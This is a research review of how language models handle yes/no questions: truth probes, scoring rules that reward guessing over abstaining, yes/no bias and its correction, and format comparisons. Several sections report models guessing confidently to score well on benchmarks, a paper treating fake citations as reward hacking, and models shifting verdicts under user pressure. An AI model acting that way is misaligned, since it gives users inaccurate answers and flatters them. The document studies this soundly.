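Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked inside models for signs of a third state besides true and false. They treat a model's support for a statement and its support for the opposite as two separate quantities. A statement counts as true for a model if support for it is high enough, false if support for the opposite is high enough, and neither if both are low. A model trained on no text about Bissau should have little support for the claim that Bissau is in Congo and little for the claim that it isn't.

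One study used 22,655 short statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half contained "not". The 6,252 "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them. The researchers tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They asked the models directly in a multiple-choice prompt and also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

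When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. Probes trained only on true and false statements also did poorly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let these probes return "neither" when they didn't arrive at exactly one label, but the probes still often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better, and the one that used every word of a statement, not just the last, generalized best to subjects it had not been trained on.

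The probes also suggest that models don't store truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one scale. The best probe's directions for "true" and "false" scored 1.93 on a measure that would be close to 1 for a single scale and can't exceed 2. Shifting a model's activations along the "true" direction changed the probability of correct completions more than that of random ones, so this direction has some effect on what the model writes. The intervention did not test the "neither" direction.

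This is good evidence that a model can contain information about gaps in its knowledge that a yes/no answer leaves out, but the invented names weaken it. A probe might be detecting strange words, and might not detect a lack of knowledge about a real place such as Bissau. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for more natural examples. A statement about a nonexistent city is also arguably false, so a model that calls it false may be correct. The results may not hold for models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

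### When abstaining pays

Even a model that can recognise its own ignorance may have no reason to admit it. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that the usual scoring of tests rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

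$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is more than zero whenever

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring favours models that guess.

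*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 open factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's errors also rose to 76.7%, so only about 9% of its additional answers were right.

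Guessing pays far more with two answers than with open questions, so it takes a larger penalty to discourage it. If a model thinks "yes" has a 30% chance of being right, it can say "no" and have a 70% chance. Its better answer is always at least 50% likely, by its own estimate, so abstaining can pay only if the threshold is above 50%:

$$\frac{L}{1+L} > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L > 1.$$

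A penalty of 1 or less never makes abstaining the better choice. At a penalty of 1, a model that is 50% sure has the same expected score whether it answers or abstains, and a model that is more sure should answer. A 75% threshold requires a penalty of *L* = 3, because *L*/(1 + *L*) must equal 0.75. The 2025 version of the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version. The table shows the expected score for answering a yes/no question, compared with zero for abstaining.

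| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | 51% sure | 80% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any confidence | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.96 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.90 | −1.00 | 0.90 |

With *m* options, the best guess is at least 1/*m* likely to be right, so abstaining can score better on average than guessing only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1/(*m* − 1), which is a third of a point for four options. The examiners' correction for guessing uses a penalty of exactly 1/(*m* − 1), so it never gives a model a reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of *L* is equivalent to a credit of *L*/(1 + *L*) for abstaining, so an "I don't know" option on a yes/no test can be the better choice only if it earns more than half a point.

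These thresholds depend on a model accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to the SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have received for never answering. A penalty can discourage low-confidence answers but not confident wrong ones.

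### Judging answers and generating them

Kalai and colleagues also use a yes/no task to explain why models produce false statements in the first place. They compare generating an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid, and prove that a model that does badly at the second must also make errors at the first. If every question has *V* valid answers and *E* plausible wrong ones, the bound is

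$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

- err is the probability that an answer the model generates is wrong.
- err_iiv is the error rate on the "Is-It-Valid" task. Half of the items are valid answers drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are wrong answers drawn at random. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. An answer counts as judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*.
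- *δ* is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to answers above that threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same answers. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

(If the questions differ, the bound uses the largest *V* and the smallest *E*.)

The factor of 2 comes from wrong answers above the threshold. Wrong answers make up half of the Is-It-Valid items, so each of the *E* wrong answers to a question adds 1/(2*E*) to the judging error if the model rates it too highly. But the model generates that answer with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice that contribution. The other terms come from valid answers that the model rates too low. If the training data puts some probability on answers below the threshold, the model must put the same amount there, give or take *δ*. At most *V*/*E* of that probability can be on valid answers,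 and the rest is on wrong ones.

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, *V*/*E*, is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the Is-It-Valid items, it must give a wrong birthday at least about 19.5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors wherever facts follow no pattern a model could learn. In a simplified setting, they show that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

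The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, that the set of plausible answers is finite, and that the questions come from the same distribution as in training, but it assumes nothing about the model's architecture. The result is mainly informative about base models. Their *δ* should be small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce its training loss. Further training can make *δ* large, and the bound may then be too weak to be informative. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense.

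A chatbot's 10% error rate on a true/false benchmark does not show that at least 20% of its open answers are wrong. The benchmark records the chatbot's stated verdicts, while err_iiv comes from the probabilities a model gives to the answers themselves. The benchmark also uses selected false items, which may be much harder or easier than random ones. A high benchmark score does not guarantee reliable open answers either, because the bound sets only a minimum for errors. Even perfect performance on the Is-It-Valid task is compatible with any rate of generated errors.

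The bound is also empty when applied to yes/no questions themselves. With one right and one wrong answer, the threshold 1/*E* is 1. No probability exceeds 1, so every answer counts as judged invalid, err_iiv is exactly one half, and the bound reduces to err ≥ 0. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with *C* options, exactly one of which is correct, and no abstention:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}.$$

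Here opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the same family could reach on the validity task with any threshold. For two options the factor is 1, so opt is not doubled. The paper's example is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It uses only "out of" in both cases, so opt is one half and the model must be wrong at least half of the time.

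### Objections to the argument

The mathematics shows that binary grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of a real model's guessing comes from that reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Its design compares questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, so the model's ability stays nearly constant while the honest answer changes. The paper presents the comparison as a complement to their argument, not a correction.

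*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstention and better calibration help, but argues that a model that says "I don't know" has still failed at the task because its picture of the world is incomplete. This is true, though Kalai and colleagues claim only that better scoring would reduce false answers, not that it would supply the missing knowledge.

Researchers disagree more sharply over whether false answers are avoidable. Mohsin and colleagues argue that they are mathematically inevitable, and one of their proofs uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer it correctly for every program, so any model must get infinitely many cases wrong. But the proof requires the model to output 1 or 0 every time, which is a forced yes/no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025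 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. This proof would not apply to a model that could decline the cases it couldn't settle, though such a model would leave some questions unanswered.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated model may have to abstain prohibitively often to become highly reliable. For example, under a penalty of 9, Model D could answer the 500 questions it is certain about and abstain on the rest, but Model C, which is 75% confident on every question, should never answer.

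Wei Xing argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that confidence thresholds would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. Xing adds that users want confident answers and that working out whether a model is sure enough takes more computation than guessing. These are commercial reasons why companies might not want cautious chatbots, and they don't affect the analysis of test scores. Kalai and colleagues do concede in their 2026 version that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts, so tests that leave the scoring rule unstated are closer to ordinary use.

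## Experiments that reword the question and keep the fact

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. More of them will call the weather good when asked "Is the weather good?" than when asked "Is the weather good or bad?" Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the effect. The usual explanation is social, since agreeing is easier than contradicting someone. The cause could also be linguistic, because "yes" may become people's default if they hear it more often than "no".

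Language models learn from human text, so they could have picked up the same habit. Researchers test for it by changing the wording of a question or the form of the answer while keeping the fact the same. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, something other than the model's knowledge is affecting them.

### A preference that changes direction

Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), tested 16 open models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo). Half were base models and half were versions trained to follow instructions. One set of 2,100 questions asked about properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Another set of 2,056 gave a sentence of context first, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" The correct answer was yes for half the questions in each set.

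Their measure of bias is the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers, divided by the number of questions. It runs from −1 for a model that always says no to +1 for one that always says yes. On a balanced test it equals the hit rate plus the false-alarm rate minus one, so in the earlier example model A, which leans towards yes, would score +0.40, and model B, which leans towards no, would score −0.40.

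Models in the same family leaned the same way on a given test, but the direction depended on the test. With no instructions or examples in the prompt, all four families leaned towards yes on the questions about properties. On the questions with context, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards no. When Bhatt and Ivanova added a one-line instruction and two worked examples, one answered yes and one answered no, MPT's slight yes-bias on the property questions became a no-bias. The examples reduced the bias in the other three families. Instruction-tuned models were less biased than their base versions, by about 0.15 on average on the property questions.

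Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that models don't share the human yes-bias, and suggest that its cause in people is therefore mainly social. The conclusion about models fits their data, but the suggestion about people is more speculative, because models learn from written text, which differs from the speech that children hear.

### Correcting the preference with log-probabilities

If a model leans towards one answer, an evaluator with access to its log-probabilities can subtract the lean. Bhatt and Ivanova tried two ways of estimating it. Their generic correction records how probable "Yes" and "No" are when the model sees no question at all, only the marker that opens a text. Their dataset-specific correction uses other questions from the same test. For question *i*, it calculates

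$$s_i = \bigl[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid Q_i) - \log p(\text{No} \mid Q_i)\bigr] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid Q_j) - \log p(\text{No} \mid Q_j)\bigr]$$

and records yes if the result is positive. The sum runs over *n* questions that don't include question *i*. If "No" beats "Yes" by 0.4 on average across those questions, but by only 0.2 on this one, the corrected answer is yes.

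The generic correction was unreliable. In one of the four combinations of dataset and prompt, it removed only 56% of the average bias, and in another it overshot so far that the models ended up about as biased in the opposite direction. The dataset-specific correction removed 91% to 106% of the average bias, with figures above 100% meaning that the models then leaned slightly the other way. It also raised average accuracy by a relative 1% to 7%.

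In their later paper, Bhatt and Ivanova tried a similar correction on 12 newer open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The models leaned moderately towards "no" on all the yes/no sets. To estimate the correction, 100 questions were enough, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no". The table shows the accuracy of the two smaller Llama models, which have 8 billion parameters.

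| Test set | Base model | Base model, corrected | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.6% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Reading short stories | 59.0% | 87.9% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |

On the short stories, the uncorrected base model scored only slightly above chance because it gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions. After correction, it was nearly as accurate as the instruction-tuned version. On the questions about properties, correction removed a seven-point gap between the two. Instruction training had mostly changed how readily the model said yes, although the uncorrected scores made it look as if the model had learned new facts.

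In signal detection terms, the correction changes the criterion but not sensitivity, because subtracting the same number from every item can't change their order. A corrected score therefore better estimates how well a model can separate true from false, though an uncorrected score better indicates the answers a user will get.

Older corrections differ in how they estimate the lean. Contextual calibration, from 2021, puts "N/A" in place of the question. Batch calibration averages over a batch of test items and needs no labels, but it will push the model too far towards no if most of the true answers in the batch are yes. On the short stories, contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 11.8 points and batch calibration raised it by 26.5, compared with 28.9 for Bhatt and Ivanova's correction.

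A correction estimated in one setting rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By that standard, 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. These figures pool yes/no questions with questions that have three or four options, but they are still good evidence against the idea that each model has a fixed preference for yes or no that an evaluator could measure once and subtract everywhere.

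### From a two-option choice to yes or no

Braun compared five phrasings of the same question. The neutral one was a two-option choice, such as "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." Three others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. The fifth asked, "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" Five models answered all the variants, about 38,000 in total, which covered 7,602 passages of legal text in English, German and Polish. The models mostly had to classify or interpret a passage, not recall a fact.

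In English, rewording the choice as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. The table gives the counts for the 3,394 English passages.

| Model | Chose the second option | Said "no" to the yes/no question | Said "yes" to "Do you agree?" | Said "yes" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,279 | 2,004 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,416 | 2,660 |
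| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | 2,557 | 1,789 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 1,289 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,417 | 1,918 |

Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The evidence is weak for the case where "no" means agreement. For the "disagree" question, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second option. But a model that answers "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is accepting the clause as valid, which is the first option. All five models answered "no" to the "disagree" question 31% to 85% less often than they had chosen the first option.

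The last two columns show the same pattern. A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", for a total of 3,394 yes answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave 4,283, and three of the other four models also gave well over 4,000. Only GPT-4o, with 3,335, was close to consistent. The English results therefore seem to reflect a tendency to reject the offered label more than a preference for the word "no". This evidence is not conclusive, because Braun used only one wording per condition and a model may misread a question about disagreeing.

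The extra "no" answers didn't always lower accuracy. For GPT-4o, the yes/no question produced 48% more correct "no" answers and 29% more wrong ones than the neutral version. For Gemma, the increases were 117% and 330%. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how many wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers a model gave to the neutral version.

Braun found no clear pattern in the other two languages. With the plain yes/no question, the change in "no" answers ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish. But each of those languages had only one task, about unfair contract terms, while English had seven, so any apparent difference between languages could be due to the tasks.

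### Whether the model knows the answer

None of these experiments separates questions a model can answer from questions it can't. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) made this separation in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* by sorting the items for each model before testing it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o on items from seven datasets.

For the three yes/no datasets (StrategyQA, BoolQ and PubMedQA), Song and colleagues turned each question into a statement and its negation. The model had to choose one of the two or "I don't know". They repeated this with the options in three orders and kept only the items on which the model's answer stayed the same. For four datasets of open questions, the model gave a short answer or replied "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o checked the answer against the key. The models could reason step by step but saw no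 reference text. Song and colleagues then sorted the items for each model by whether it knew the answer, held a wrong belief or had no relevant knowledge.

The researchers then asked about each item in two ways, once as a yes/no question and once as a two-option choice whose options corresponded to yes and no. For each format they calculated

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on false items} - \text{accuracy on true items}.$$

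A positive value means that the model leans towards no. On a balanced test where the model always answers, it equals Bhatt and Ivanova's bias with the sign reversed. The negative bias score is half the difference between the formats:

$$\mathrm{NBS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{choice}}\bigr).$$

The subtraction is meant to separate a preference for the word "No" from real doubt about the fact, which should affect both formats equally. For example, GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer some questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that requires several steps of reasoning. On those questions, its Δ was 0.445 in the yes/no format and −0.033 in the choice format, which gives a negative bias score of 0.24. Qwen's Δ on such questions was 0.971 in the yes/no format. To get a Δ that high, it must have answered "No" to almost every question, getting at least 97% of the false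 items right and at most 3% of the true ones.

Song and colleagues report that the score was positive in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset where knowledge was absent. That would be 24 combinations, but their table of underlying values shows 23. The same table shows 22 positive scores out of 28 for questions where the model knew the answer, so the count is less informative than it looks. The size of the score does change with knowledge, as these averages over the seven datasets show.

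| Negative bias score | Model knows the answer | Model holds a wrong belief | Model has no relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Three of the four models leaned much further towards "no" in the yes/no format when they didn't know the answer, which Song and colleagues describe as a shortcut. The exception was Mistral, which had four of the five negative scores among the 28. Size doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-4o is much larger than Mistral and had a stronger bias.

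A weakness of the score is that it can be positive even when the yes/no answers show no lean, because it is a difference. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its average Δ in the yes/no format was 0.002, which is effectively balanced. Its score was above zero only because it leaned towards the yes-equivalent option in the choice format.

A model can also lean towards no because it is misinformed. If it wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should honestly answer no to both "Is Canberra the capital?" and "Is Melbourne the capital?" Song and colleagues made sure that their false items never matched the model's own wrong answer, so a misinformed model had good reason to answer no to both true and false items. Comparing the formats should remove most of this effect, but it would look like bias in the yes/no score alone.

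### Adding context, permission to abstain, or reasoning

Supplying a passage that contained the answer reduced the bias. On questions the models had lacked the knowledge to answer, Llama's score fell from 0.40 to 0.09 and Qwen's from 0.28 to 0.10. This supports the idea that much of the preference for "no" comes from not knowing the answer.

Allowing the models to reply "Unanswerable" had a similar effect. Llama's score fell to 0.13, GPT-4o's to 0.05 and Qwen's to about zero. The scores fell because, with a few exceptions, the models changed "no" answers to "Unanswerable" much more readily than "yes" answers. The table shows how many of their yes/no answers changed.

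| Share that became "unanswerable" | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present, correct "yes" | 7.4% | 8.9% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Knowledge present, correct "no" | 25.4% | 59.8% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| Knowledge absent, correct "yes" | 42.7% | 30.1% | 13.6% | 33.6% |
| Knowledge absent, correct "no" | 78.3% | 93.9% | 36.6% | 55.4% |
| Knowledge absent, wrong "yes" | 66.7% | 45.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
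| Knowledge absent, wrong "no" | 78.5% | 93.8% | 41.2% | 61.7% |

When a model didn't know the fact, its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so withdrawing them makes the test more accurate. In that group, 94% of Qwen's correct "no" answers disappeared, as did 94% of its wrong ones.

Qwen also withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions it had answered correctly during sorting (second row), while GPT-4o withdrew 7%. Some of these withdrawals may be due to a difference in the prompts rather than excessive caution. The sorting prompts allowed step-by-step reasoning and the later ones did not, so a model might have worked out an answer in the first stage that it couldn't produce immediately in the second.

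Song and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased the negative bias score. In one example, GPT-4o was asked, "Did the author of *Elizabeth and After* attend the University of Toronto?" It correctly said yes when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it named the author, Matt Cohen, but said no on the grounds that there was no widely available information that he had attended the university.

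This effect is less general than it appears from the scores. In the group without knowledge, reasoning raised the average Δ in the yes/no format from 0.27 to 0.42 for GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.33 for Mistral, but lowered it for Llama and Qwen. Qwen's yes/no answers became slightly more balanced, yet its negative bias score still rose from 0.28 to 0.41. Reasoning had removed Qwen's lean towards the no-equivalent option in the choice format, which widened the gap between the formats.

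The researchers also tried a smaller change to the prompt, keeping the question but listing the answers as "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". This usually reduced the bias towards "no" in every model except Mistral. The models then only had to print a letter, so the reduction suggests that part of the bias comes from writing the word "No" itself.

### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

Listing the answers under letters still leaves several possible causes. A model that says "yes" is endorsing a proposition, printing a particular word and, in most prompts, choosing the option that comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, by Haonan Huang, separates these three effects with 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The questions cover 20 moral dilemmas and have no factual answers, but the design would work equally well for factual questions.

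Each dilemma comes with a pair of questions, one asking whether the model approves of an action and the other whether it opposes it. A consistent model says yes to one and no to the other. Huang adds the two probabilities of "yes" and subtracts one, which gives zero for a consistent model and −1 for a model that says no to both. The same pair then appears with the printed options reversed, so that "no" comes before "yes". If *d*₁ is the result with "yes" first and *d*₂ the result with "no" first, then

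$$\text{word effect} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

Averaging the two orders isolates the preference for the word "no", because a preference for the second option changes sign when the order is reversed and cancels out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a *d*₁ of −0.91, close to saying no to everything. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21, which implies a *d*₂ of −0.49. An evaluator who used only the order "yes or no" would have overestimated the model's preference for the word "no".

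The average doesn't distinguish a pull towards the word from a pull towards the verdict it expresses. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant which verdict. Sonnet 4.5's pull almost disappeared, so it had no general tendency to reject what the questions proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna's *d*₁ was only −0.08, which would pass an ordinary consistency check, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever verb the question used. That is closer to human acquiescence than a preference for the word "yes" would be. In the yes/no format, a pull towards the word "no" had probably been cancelling it.

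Substantial reasoning reduced the largest effects. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, reasoning nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. Asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee it, though. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

All of these effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly evenly split between answers, and they disappeared where it strongly favoured one. Song and colleagues found much the same for facts, with the strongest lean towards "no" on facts the model hadn't learned. The yes/no format should therefore distort scores little on facts that a model has learned well and most on difficult ones. Huang's figures may not generalise, because the million trials covered only 20 dilemmas.

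### Negative questions and other languages

The meaning of "yes" or "no" in reply to a negative question can depend on the language, a problem that counterbalancing doesn't remove. In English, answering "no" to "Isn't Canberra the capital?" usually means that it isn't. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") can confirm the negative, while German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting it.

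Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, again with moral questions. They had each model start its reply with yes or no and continue in a full sentence. They scored each reply once by its opening word and once by what the sentence asserted, as judged by a separate model. The two scores differed on 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" A factual test that used negative questions and scored only the first word could mark a large share of answers wrong even though the model had the fact right.

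On ordinary questions, every model leaned toward "no" in every language, with an average bias of −0.11. On the previous experiment's scale, that would be −0.22, compared with −0.91 for Sonnet 4.5. The size of the bias depended mostly on the particular combination of model and language, so a correction estimated in English might fail in Korean even for the same model.

### Why studies find opposite biases

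Some of the disagreement arises because papers use "yes-bias" to mean different things. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses it for going along with a user's mistaken beliefs in mathematics, rather than for answering "yes". For example, a model might "solve" a problem that contains a contradiction. GPT-5.2 did so on 36% of such problems, and on 70% after the researchers excluded those that were too hard for it. *All Accept No Reject* (2026) uses the term for models approving too many manuscripts as peer reviewers. Several models approved more than 98% of the 137 they reviewed. A model could do either of these things and still say "no" too often to plain factual questions.

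The wording of the prompt can also reverse the result. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions with synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement, and stronger phrases of that kind. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. Antonyms caused particular trouble. An antonym usually reverses the right answer, as when "Is Canberra north of Sydney?" becomes "Is Canberra south of Sydney?", so a model that keeps its answer contradicts itself. Some of these tendencies were present before the models were trained as assistants, and that training did not fully remove them. An earlier study, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), found that worked examples in the prompt reduced the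 effect.

Pressure from a user can instead shift yes/no answers towards "no". In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found this shift when they had a user disagree with or question the moral verdicts of eleven models, then asked for the verdicts again. Some of what looks like giving in to the user may therefore be the model saying "no" more often.

Models also differ in which answer they favour on the same task. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured yes on logic questions and others no. These included current models that reason before answering. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) gave 14 models that grade other models' work both positive and negative versions of the same prompt, and found that some model families leaned towards agreement and others towards rejection. A study of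 only a few models can therefore easily find a consistent bias that a different selection of models would reverse.

An average score can hide inconsistency across phrasings. A model that gets one version of each question right and the opposite version wrong has 50% accuracy but is never consistent. *FramingQA* (2026) found cases close to this in law, medicine and finance, where open models had moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency.

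The experiments most relevant to factual accuracy, by Bhatt and Ivanova, Braun, and Song and colleagues, are also the oldest, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The strongest model they tested was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and still found a preference for "no", but on moral questions. The bias that Song and colleagues measured may therefore be a different size in current models. Newer models know more, so fewer questions on an old test should fall into the group where the bias was strongest. A new test with harder questions would put more questions in that group.

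## Comparisons of yes/no questions with other formats

Models usually score higher on yes/no questions than on open questions about the same facts, which is expected because random guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right. Their yes/no scores can be higher or lower than their multiple-choice scores. To measure the effect of format, an evaluator has to ask about the same facts in each format. Many comparisons instead use whatever questions an exam contains, so a low true/false score may only mean that the true/false questions covered harder material.

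### Exams with different questions in each format

*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested twelve models on 871 art-history questions in seven formats. Most of the questions came from an Italian publisher's school exercises on Renaissance painting, and 203 multiple-choice questions came from American Advanced Placement exams. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score on single-answer multiple choice, at 96.5%, but scored only 58.7% on true/false.

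Each of the 83 true/false items is a series of statements, and Spinaci and colleagues score the share that the model classifies correctly. Blind guessing therefore earns 50% on average, however long the series is. By that standard Gemini's score is very poor, at about 17% after correcting for guessing. If a model had to get all *m* statements right to earn credit, that alone could explain a low score, because blind guessing would succeed with probability 1/2^*m*, or about 6% for four statements.

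Across all twelve models, however, accuracy on true/false and single-answer multiple choice did not differ significantly in a regression. The odds of a correct answer were 0.94 times as high for true/false as for multiple choice, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.15. The regression estimates one effect per format across all the models, so it can hide a large drop in a single model. It also counts each answer as either right or wrong, and the researchers don't explain how they classified a series that was partly right. If they counted only perfect series as right, the 1/2^*m* problem would affect the regression, though it doesn't affect the raw scores.

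Language further complicates the comparison because all the true/false items are in Italian, and only the multiple-choice items come in both languages. The regression therefore estimates the effect of Italian from the multiple-choice items alone, on the assumption that it is the same for true/false items. In that estimate, Italian cuts the odds of a correct answer by more than half, but this may partly reflect the different subject matter of the two sources.

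Models found it much harder to fill gaps in a text with their own words. Their odds of answering correctly were 0.43 times those for single-answer multiple choice, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 94.6% to 23.9%. Spinaci and colleagues take such results as evidence that models recognise answers more easily than they produce them. But when gap-filling questions came with a list of words to choose from, the odds were even lower, at 0.26 times those for multiple choice. Because each format has its own questions, some of these differences may come from the texts rather than the format.

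The true/false items were also the worst at separating strong models from weak ones. The correlation between a model's result on an item and its total score averaged 0.25 for true/false and 0.61 for single-answer multiple choice. Guessing is a more likely cause than the researchers' explanation, which is that true/false items gave partial credit for individual statements. A model that knows nothing about Renaissance painting can get about half the statements right by guessing. Both gap-filling formats also gave partial credit, and their correlations averaged just over 0.5.

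A smaller study, *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on the rules of Scrum, a framework for organising the work of software teams. Average accuracy was lowest on true/false questions, at about 87.5%, compared with 88.2% on questions with several correct options and 94.5% on single-answer multiple choice.

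There were only 32 questions in each format, so the seven-point gap between true/false and single-answer multiple choice amounts to about two questions. Its standard error is also about seven points, so the gap could easily be chance. Averaging over three models adds limited precision because all three got some of the same questions wrong. The models had also answered the full bank of 993 questions, and comparing its 249 true/false questions with its 591 single-answer ones would have been more precise. Vilar and colleagues warn that individual questions may have disproportionately influenced the results.

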